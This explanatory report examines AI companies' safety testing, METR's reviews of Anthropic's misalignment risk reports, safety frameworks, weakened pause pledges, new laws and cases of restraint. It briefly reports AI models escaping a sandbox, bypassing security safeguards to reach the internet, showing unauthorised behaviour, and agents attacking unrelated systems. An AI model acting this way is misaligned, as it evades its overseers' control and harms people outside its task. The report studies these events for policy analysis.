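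OpenAI's staff have not always known who was responsible for safety work. In April 2025 a spokesperson told Obsolete that the company's safety advisory group, which advises on catastrophic risks and the safeguards they require, had been working under a new leader for two months. Speaking of OpenAI's safety procedures, a former employee said they "could never really tell what we had promised" or whether the company had done it.

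Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy, has also criticized how Anthropic uses its resources, pointing to its deals for $500 billion of computing power and its heavy use of computing to speed up AI research, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that these were ordinary business. He also listed steps Anthropic had taken for safety to its own disadvantage, including strict biological safeguards and extensive safety reports.

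Neither list, as Mowshowitz summarises them, includes a figure for safety spending. Such a figure would also be hard to interpret, because some work, such as training a model to follow instructions, serves both the product and safety, and a company could count all, some or none of it. Two companies could report very different shares for the same work, so a change over time within one company would be more informative, provided that the company didn't change its definition of safety spending.

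### METR's review of Anthropic

Testing times and budgets indicate how much effort a company makes, but not whether the work is good enough. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports address that more directly.

In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from "very low" in its previous report. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to be good at doing harm covertly, that severe and widespread hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably prevent many of the possible catastrophes.

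In October, METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) judged, as a best guess, that the risk had indeed been low as of July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or to the training meant to align the models with human aims.

They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. Anthropic had also shown them examples that it left out of the public version. These examples led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

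If the risk is low mainly because the models' abilities are limited, the reassurance weakens with each more capable model. Anthropic would need better safeguards, or better evidence of alignment, to keep the risk where it was. The review also came three months after the date it assessed. Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1 by then, so readers in October had an outside opinion on the summer's models but not on the newest one.

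The reviewers called their work "relatively lightweight" and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review. It made no redactions, and METR changed some wording but none of its conclusions. Anthropic deserves credit for letting such criticism be published, although a veto could still discourage a reviewer from being blunt.

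When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, it agreed that the risk was very low but considered several of the supporting claims weak. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the danger of AI automating AI research. METR expected Anthropic to revise the report and prepared an updated review to cover the changes.

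Anthropic later gave METR much better access. According to Akinai (2026), writing for a Japanese news site, Anthropic announced in October that six METR staff could use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk assessment team, and that Anthropic would have no veto over their published risk analysis. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November and drawing on extensive private data, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold for automated research.

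METR and Anthropic largely agree about how dangerous the models were, but they disagree about how well Anthropic has supported its conclusions and whether it would notice if the danger grew. A company in a hurry could well produce this kind of record, but a careful one could too, because nobody has a settled method for measuring misalignment.

### Is competition the cause?

Testing could have become shorter for reasons unrelated to rivals. Software can now run in hours some tests that once took people weeks. A company may also release smaller updates more often, and a model that differs little from the last one may need fewer new tests. Each explanation predicts a different pattern:

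| Cause of shorter testing | Amount of testing completed | Where testing gets shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | Falls | Around rivals' launches, even for major new models |
| Automation | Stays level or rises | Across most models, whatever rivals do |
| Smaller updates | Falls | Mainly for models that change little |

Competition is the explanation that best fits what the Financial Times' sources said about OpenAI. They said the company tested its models less thoroughly and for less time because it wanted to keep up with rivals. Automation alone would not make testing less thorough. But the sources could have misjudged their managers' motives, and other differences between GPT-4 and o3 could explain the change in testing.

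The explanation that updates are smaller is plausible for many releases, but the GPT-4o case shows the risk of relying on it. OpenAI expected that update to be fairly subtle, but its several modest changes had a much larger effect in combination. A developer that tests less because an update looks small is assuming that its effects are small before testing has shown it.

There is also evidence against a general decline in safety work. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment that METR ran in February and March 2026 (*Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, 2026). METR examined the risk that AI agents working inside the companies could act against their developers' wishes, which a test of a public chatbot would largely miss. According to Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic also reported slowing some of their training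 to improve safety.

More safety work may not make the models safer, however, because they are also becoming more capable. Cotra also points out that companies report good results on alignment tests without making clear whether training just taught the models to do well on those tests. A company could therefore run more tests and publish longer reports each year, and still know less about its newest model than it knew about the previous one.

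To separate the possible causes, researchers would need a dated record of every release. It would show when the final version was ready, when each test began and ended, how many staff hours and how much computing power the tests used, and which planned tests the company dropped. It would also show each change to the launch date and the reason for it. Researchers could then compare testing times with the size of each model's improvement and with the dates of rivals' launches.

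Unexpected launches by rivals would be especially useful evidence, because a company could not have planned its testing around them. Suppose a company schedules four weeks of testing for each of ten major models, and a rival launches unexpectedly during five of those testing periods. If the company cuts testing to two weeks only for those five models, competition is the likely cause. If testing takes two weeks for all ten but the company still completes every planned test, automation is a better explanation.

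Researchers should also count the serious problems that appear only after release. If automated tests are a good substitute for the lost weeks of testing, users should not find more of these problems in models that were tested for less time, after adjusting for how capable and widely used each model is. Companies would probably not want to publish all of these records, since the dates alone could reveal their plans to competitors. Evaluators with the kind of access METR now has at Anthropic could examine the records privately and publish only the overall pattern.

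## What do published safety frameworks oblige a company to do?

An evaluator has to know how much testing a company promised to tell from release records whether it cut that testing short. Companies make most of those promises in their safety frameworks, and many of them wrote a framework because of an agreement made in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen organisations committed in the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) to publish a framework before the next AI summit, in France. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI.

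The signatories, including xAI, agreed to assess the risks of a frontier model before releasing it and, where appropriate, before and during training. They agreed to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and to explain how they would keep risks below them. If no safeguard could do that, they pledged to pause, committing "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

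The agreement leaves much to the companies, however. Each one sets its own thresholds and decides whether its safeguards are good enough. It may keep commercially sensitive details private, and it may change its approach later if it publicly explains why. The agreement includes no penalty for breaking a promise. The most useful line for outsiders comes at the end, where the signatories accept that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached".

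By December 2025, ten of the sixteen were on METR's list of companies with a published policy. The other six were IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai.

### The parts of a framework

METR compared the twelve policies on its list and found that all of them describe safeguards for released models, some form of accountability, and a way of updating the policy. Nine set capability thresholds, and nine give conditions for halting a release. Eight give conditions for halting development, which is a stronger promise because a model can be dangerous before anyone outside the company uses it. xAI's policy gives conditions for halting a release but not for halting development.

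A framework starts from a threat model, meaning a plausible path from a model's abilities to a catastrophe. For biological weapons, a common threat model is that a chatbot helps someone who lacks the necessary training. The company then sets a threshold for how much help is too much. Anthropic's current framework, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), sets the threshold at a model that can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain weapons with serious potential for catastrophe and use them. OpenAI's "High" threshold is "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables novices to create known biological or chemical threats. Google DeepMind's threshold is help to people with low to medium resources that adds to the expected harm "at severe scale".

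"Counterfactual" means compared with what the person could have done anyway, so the result depends on which comparison a company chooses. OpenAI compares its model with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind with a world without generative AI. Both comparisons stay fixed as chatbots improve. If a company instead compared each new model with what its rivals already offered, each model could be more dangerous than the last without any of them crossing the threshold.

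These thresholds describe what somebody could do in the world, which no test measures directly, so a company has to choose tests that stand in for it. METR reports that xAI and the coding start-up Magic rely heavily on numerical benchmarks, while most of the others do not. Benchmark scores are easy to check but may measure the wrong thing. Companies can consider more evidence if they use judgement instead, but outsiders will find the result harder to dispute. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet say in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold.

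A tester who gives a model poor instructions or no tools will underestimate what it can do. Seven of the twelve companies say they try to bring out a model's full abilities in testing, and nine say when or how often they will test. METR does not list xAI in either group.

Once a model crosses a threshold, the company has to add safeguards. OpenAI will not release a "High" model until it has sufficiently minimised the risk, but it can keep developing the model under appropriate security. A "Critical" model, which could for example enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new kind of biological threat, needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as those it already uses against chemical and biological misuse. These include filters, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who find ways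 round the filters, and security against theft of the model.

### Who decides, and who can change the rules

At Anthropic, staff experts draft a risk report every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development and release can proceed. After deciding, they tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees meant to hold the company to its mission.

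Those two bodies must approve the report themselves in one case, when Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by "marginal risk", the argument that its own models add little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. An extra check is sensible here, since a company under pressure from rivals would find this argument the most tempting.

Several other provisions make it harder for managers to ignore the policy quietly. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted risk report. Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, and the board gets a quarterly update on those complaints. About once a year, an outside firm reviews whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, though not whether the results were safe. A risk report must get a full outside review only if it is heavily redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, one that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating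 AI research. The trust can also ask for a review at any time.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer also propose changes to the policy. The board approves them after consulting the trust, and Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect. Anthropic has issued nine versions since September 2023, five of them between 24 February and 8 July 2026.

Some of the changes are technical but can determine whether a duty applies. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at up to five times the cost. It also counts if AI progress has doubled in speed and the automation of research is a plausible cause. Anthropic defines doubling as two years' progress in one, so if the effective computing power behind a model normally grows 9-fold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold.

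In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the threshold is not crossed if AI tools only offset a slowdown from other causes. Suppose that without AI tools a year's progress would have fallen from a factor of 9 to a factor of 3, and that the tools bring it back up to 9. The tools have doubled the speed of progress, because 9 is 3 squared, but the overall speed is the same as before. Anthropic reasons that a steady trend may well stay steady, whereas the threshold is meant to catch runaway acceleration. The drawback is that very heavy automation could go on for some time without triggering the duties that depend on the threshold.

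The policy also contains both goals and promises about how Anthropic will treat those goals, and the two are easy to confuse. Anthropic describes the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap as public goals and "not hard commitments", but it undertakes to report whether it meets them and to try not to lower a goal simply because it can't reach it. In February 2026, for example, it set a goal of building an internal system that could find ways round its weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its public reward scheme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it finished in October, almost three months early. Anthropic graded its own work, but it had published the goal and the date beforehand, so outsiders could at least have seen a failure.

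### The retreat from pause pledges

Anthropic's original policy contained the best-known pause pledge. The company wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy tied each level of capability to the safeguards needed to keep risk acceptable. Anthropic dropped the pledge in version 3.0 of the policy, which it announced on 24 February 2026.

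OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already made their promises more conditional, OpenAI in its April 2025 Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind in the February 2025 edition of its Frontier Safety Framework.

| Company | Earlier promise | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pause training if safety procedures fall behind (2023) | "Would strongly consider pausing", with a duty to delay only in certain competitive situations (2026) |
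| OpenAI | Release a model only if its risk after safeguards is "medium" or lower (2023) | May lower its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | Put release or development on hold, or take other protective steps, if safeguards are not ready (2024) | May follow its own protocols only if others in the field adopt similar ones (2025) |

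OpenAI can use its competitor clause to lower its own requirements only if it confirms that a rival's release has changed the level of risk and judges that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall danger. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. If OpenAI kept to these conditions, they would prevent a silent race to the bottom, but a careless company could still gradually lower the standard of a more careful one.

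Meta was blunter in its 2025 framework, writing "we will stop development" if a model reached the critical risk threshold and the company could not reduce the risk. A panel of outside reviewers convened by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against catastrophic AI risk, later named Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as companies that had weakened or eliminated such commitments. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. Several of the reviewers are prominent advocates of stricter controls, but the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind support their finding. METR's count of eight policies with conditions for halting development predates Anthropic's rewrite, so it may now be too high.

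Anthropic has kept a duty to delay in two situations, both involving highly capable models:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind. Anthropic must then match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it does.

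Neither applies when a less careful rival is close behind. In the race models described earlier, companies usually cut their precautions because a rival is close, so Anthropic has made no binding promise for the situation where one would matter most. Anthropic concedes that it often won't have enough information to tell which situation it is in.

### Does it help to stop alone?

Anthropic's main reason for the change is that a company that paused alone could leave the world less safe. Its competitors would continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made no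 sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In a statement to Business Insider, the company also cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

Suppose that four companies each create an independent 1% chance of catastrophe a year. Together they create a chance of about 3.9%, which falls to about 3.0% if one of them stops. Anyone who argues that stopping alone wouldn't help therefore has to show that the other three would become more dangerous as a result, for instance because they would speed up or because they had been relying on the fourth company's safety research.

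Both effects are possible. In Gan's model, described earlier, one lab's restraint can make the others go faster under some conditions. But the company making this argument profits from the conclusion, and it makes its own estimate of how much its rivals depend on it. The argument is weaker still for a company that does little safety research or doesn't share what it finds.

Critics have focused on trust. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the new version posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned the company might withdraw key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The post concedes that people easily got the impression of a binding promise to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. A critic replying to the same post on LessWrong recalled being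 told by Anthropic employees more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company.

These accounts are compatible because the policy's text allowed for revision, but some Anthropic staff described it as a firm commitment when defending the company. Anyone who took a job at Anthropic or supported it on that basis has a fair complaint, even if the company followed its own amendment procedure. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the matter closely think Anthropic broke its commitments, and some have concluded that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything.

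Conditional promises also have a general weakness. If three companies each promise to be careful provided that the other two are, they all keep their word whether all three are careful or all three are careless. One company has to go first, and an unconditional pledge was one way to do that.

A company can hold back without having promised to. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A pledge would have let outsiders know in advance when to expect a pause and let them complain if none came. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping AI development altogether "both infeasible and undesirable" and outlines a law to govern its pace instead.

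### Promises with a law behind them

Governments have begun to turn parts of these voluntary frameworks into legal duties. California was the first US state to do so, with Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. Its main duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting their affiliates.

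The law, as quoted by METR, requires such a company to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework describing, among other things, its thresholds for catastrophic risk. The company must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the time of its release. It must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about how well it follows its framework. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow the company's own framework.

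A company that breaks a promise in its published California framework can be breaking the law, but the law lets it weaken the promise first. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law also covers only catastrophic risk, defined as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. That definition doesn't cover a chatbot that produces fake intimate images of real people, however many victims there are.

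New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar. Under the terms she agreed with legislators, large developers must publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The terms also provide for an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

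The European Union's AI Act applies to companies that offer their models in the EU, wherever they are based. A developer has to assess and reduce "systemic risk" if its model is powerful enough, which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A voluntary code of practice details how to comply, but developers that don't sign it must still meet the Act's requirements. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

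Under the code, a company gives its framework to the EU's AI Office and publishes a summary if this is needed to deal with systemic risk, so the public may see less than the regulator. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which is much more than in the United States.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has no such penalties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.) The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, and it is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

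| Rule | Who must comply | What the company must publish | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Framework and a report on each new frontier model | $1 million per violation | In effect since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Safety protocols | $1 million, then $3 million | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
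| EU AI Act and code | Developers of the most powerful models offered in the EU | Summary of the framework, where needed | 3% of turnover or €15 million | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
| White House Accord | Six companies that signed | A roadmap for technical controls | None | First deadlines on 31 December 2026 |

The enforcement record is therefore short. Only California's law has given authorities nearly a full year to seek penalties from frontier developers.

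The accord set no deadlines at first. The companies agreed to some in early December at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The White House's statement on the deadlines lists SpaceX in place of xAI, which SpaceX owns. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

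Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The order of the deadlines is also awkward, because the auditors are due a month before the standards, which the companies set themselves. Auditors who arrive early could help make the standards stricter, but if they may only check whether a company met its own minimum, they can give a clean report to a company that set a very low one.

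The White House was considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. In October the task force told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", as quoted in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Companies that sell to the government, or hope to avoid stricter laws, may have reason to heed the warning even without the threat of a fine.

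### Do these laws reward vague promises?

A law that holds a company to its own framework may lead the company to write vaguer commitments, because violations of specific ones are easier to prove. Suppose one developer promises four weeks of testing before every major release and once manages only three. It could face a penalty in California for breaking its promise. If a second developer promises "appropriate testing" and tests for three days, a prosecutor would struggle to prove a violation, even though the second developer took much less care.

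This is an inference from the incentives, and the evidence for it is mixed. Anthropic's framework has become less specific. It used to list the controls that each safety level required, and now mostly calls for a "strong argument" that risks are low. The largest move away from specifics came in February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect. But Anthropic had already made its testing methods and required safeguards less prescriptive in October 2024, almost a year before Newsom signed the law, on the grounds that specific methods went out of date. Its stated reasons in 2026 were rigidity and competition, not liability.

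California's fines are also too small to explain much by themselves. A company that broke its framework on ten releases might owe up to $10 million, which is 2% of the minimum revenue at which these duties apply and a far smaller share of the leading developers' revenue. Companies would probably worry more about a public finding that they had broken their own safety rules, especially if injured people could use the finding in court.

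A company can also put its legal and voluntary commitments in separate documents. Anthropic deals with SB 53 in what it calls "separate compliance frameworks" and describes the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. This could let a company make ambitious voluntary promises without risking a fine each time it falls short. It could equally mean that a court would not enforce the promises people quote. The ban on misleading statements may reduce this difference between the documents, because a company can break the law by misrepresenting how it manages catastrophic risk in either one.

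Lawmakers can limit vagueness by prescribing what a framework must contain. According to METR, the EU code calls for measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. A developer that signed the code would have to define a level of danger in advance, clearly enough for someone else to tell when a model reached it. A promise of "appropriate testing" would not be enough. The developer would still choose the level, though, and could set it well above anything it expected to build that year.

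## Which companies have held back, and what did it cost them?

The American rules described above can penalize a company for breaking its own framework, but they don't make it slow down, so a company that gives up speed, revenue or capability for safety usually does so by choice. This section calls that choice restraint. It doesn't count calls for other companies to slow down, because a chief executive can sign an open letter and still launch a model soon afterward.

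Restraint is most convincing when a company loses something by it and has no motive other than safety. Announcing that a model is too dangerous to release can be good advertising, and a company short of computing power may have to delay a launch anyway.

### Models held back

In July 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, postponed the release of an open-weight model, one that people can download and run on their own computers, to allow more safety tests. The extra care made sense because OpenAI could not recall the model once it was released. OpenAI released it in early August. The delay was short and the model was free, so OpenAI probably lost little revenue.

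Anthropic gave up more with Claude Mythos Preview. It announced the model on 7 April 2026 but let only a small group of partners use it, so they could find and fix weaknesses in their software before attackers had a similar model. The programmer Simon Willison thought the restriction sounded necessary (*Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*, 2026). The model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

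Anthropic held back Mythos Preview, a model that many programmers would have paid for. According to WaveSpeed, an AI vendor, it scored 93.9% on a test of repairing real software, while Anthropic's previous best model scored 80.8%, so the new model failed about a third as often. Anthropic published a 244-page model card for Mythos Preview, its first for a model it was not selling, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

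Anthropic also promised its partners up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic Unveils Claude Mythos Preview With Partner-Only Access Under Project Glasswing*. The credits cost Anthropic less than their face value, because it pays only for the computing. It probably lost more in sales, but that loss was temporary. From 1 September, less than five months after the announcement, anybody could use Claude Fable 5.1, the version of Mythos 5.1 with stricter safeguards, according to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*.

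The danger from Anthropic's model was real. It had found a 27-year-old bug in the operating system OpenBSD and a 16-year-old one in the video software FFmpeg, and the people who maintain those programs could check such findings for themselves. Some people suspected that the restriction was a publicity stunt. InfoQ (2026) described a Reddit discussion in which commenters recalled GPT-2, an early model that OpenAI had announced but withheld over safety concerns. The restriction did bring Anthropic attention, and the partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, all valuable customers for any AI company.

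Scarce computing power is a weaker explanation. A company without computing power to spare probably wouldn't have offered $100 million worth of free use, although a general release would have needed far more. OpenAI later limited the initial release of GPT-5.6, but the US government had asked it to, so this is weak evidence that rivals were following Anthropic's example.

### OpenAI's pauses

Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused frontier training in August 2026 and moved resources to safety because an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment in which developers test a model. OpenAI was also slowing the release of new models, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model*.

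In late September OpenAI again paused training of its most advanced models, so the first pause had evidently ended or had covered only some of the work. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that this time an internal model had bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards".

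On 28 September OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. Beaumont called this a delay, but the Otago Daily Times described it as a cancellation in its headline, *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026). A delay costs a company some weeks of sales, while a cancellation can waste most of what it spent on training.

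OpenAI also had commercial reasons to be careful. Few businesses want software that ignores its instructions, so fixing this model was partly ordinary quality control. The announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when looking responsible would help the company.

OpenAI was also short of computing power. Earlier that month, heavy use of GPT-6 Astra had led it to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). A pause in training can free chips for paying customers, so the shortage meant OpenAI gave up less by pausing. It doesn't explain why OpenAI would withhold a model it had already trained. To judge how much the pause was about safety, outsiders would need to know whether the freed chips went to safety research or to ChatGPT.

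### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic says it acted before anything went wrong. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had postponed pre-training its next generation of models from November until at least January, to protect the models better against theft and improve their alignment. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the pause in general releases mentioned earlier, which Anthropic tied to better misuse filters, had already delayed some launches.

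Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, it would be giving up about half its lead. In recent months it had also moved dozens of technical staff from improving its models' capabilities to working on alignment, security and safeguards. More than 100 others were now following, including several of its most senior capabilities leaders.

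The transfers are the hardest part to explain as self-interest, since those people would otherwise have been improving Anthropic's products. But some of the security work has an obvious commercial benefit. Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, which any company would want to do whether or not it worried about catastrophe.

Investors did not obviously punish the delay. Anthropic had gone public earlier in November at $83 a share, and the price had dipped below that the week before the announcement. On the day of the announcement, the shares were up about 8% in early trading, at $98.85, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), though share prices move for many reasons.

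In another, much milder measure, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve future models. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, and The Straits Times attributed the difference to pressure from investors and the AI race. Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 were roughly 12 weeks apart. At that pace, a 14-day wait takes up a sixth of the time between models, while 60 to 90 days would take up most or all of it.

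The two-week wait sets research back by less than two weeks, because researchers can keep using the previous model. METR found that AI help was making Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast. If researchers had no AI help for two weeks, they would lose about one week's progress at the faster pace. They should lose less if they are missing only the newest model, unless it is far more useful than the previous one. Amodei described the waiting period as an experiment that might get longer.

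Rivals had not clearly followed Anthropic's delay with their own by the time of the announcement. The day before, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for the leap in its Gemini model, Constantin reported. On the day itself, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay proposing shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Lotz mentions no new delay at OpenAI.

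Amodei says that Anthropic has given up revenue or a large part of its lead "at many points" to serve its mission. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, but at other times it doesn't, or circumstances force its decisions in ways outsiders can't easily see. The pre-training delay is one of the better examples in support of Amodei's claim, because Anthropic gave its length, the reason for it and a month when people can check whether training has started.

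### Calls for everyone to slow down

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Musk signed it while he was setting up xAI. He gave up almost nothing by signing, because Grok did not appear until November of that year. A six-month pause would have ended before xAI had a product to delay, and it would have held back the companies xAI needed to catch. Musk may well have meant what he signed, but his signature alone is not enough to show whether he did.

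Amodei thought a pause made little sense then, because models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, and researchers would have learned little from studying them for longer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement published on 28 July 2026. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, according to Fortune (2026). They asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary, but this did not commit their employers to slowing down. Some signatories wanted more. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming acceleration to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction" and said companies had to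 coordinate to survive, as quoted in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Amodei went further in September, a few days after Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

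Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access. Altman and Musk quickly said they agreed with Amodei, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed the call.

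David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, replied that if the companies want to slow down, they don't need the government's permission (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*).

### Why companies wait for one another

Sacks is right that any company can slow down alone, but it may not have a reason to. Suppose two equally matched companies are competing for a prize worth 100 to the winner, and a catastrophe would leave both with nothing.

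If both companies race, there is a 40% chance of catastrophe, and each wins half the time when there isn't one, so each can expect 0.6 × 50 = 30. If both hold back, the chance of catastrophe falls to 10% and each can expect 0.9 × 50 = 45. If only one races, the chance is 30%, and the racer wins nine times out of ten when there is no catastrophe. The racer can expect 0.7 × 90 = 63, and the careful company 0.7 × 10 = 7.

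| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A 45, B 45 | A 7, B 63 |
| A races | A 63, B 7 | A 30, B 30 |

Both companies prefer holding back together to racing together. But if B holds back, A gets 63 by racing and only 45 by holding back. If B races, A gets 30 by racing and 7 by holding back. A therefore races whatever it expects B to do, B reasons the same way, and both end up with 30. This is the prisoner's dilemma. The numbers are invented, and the dilemma would disappear if racing gave a much smaller advantage.

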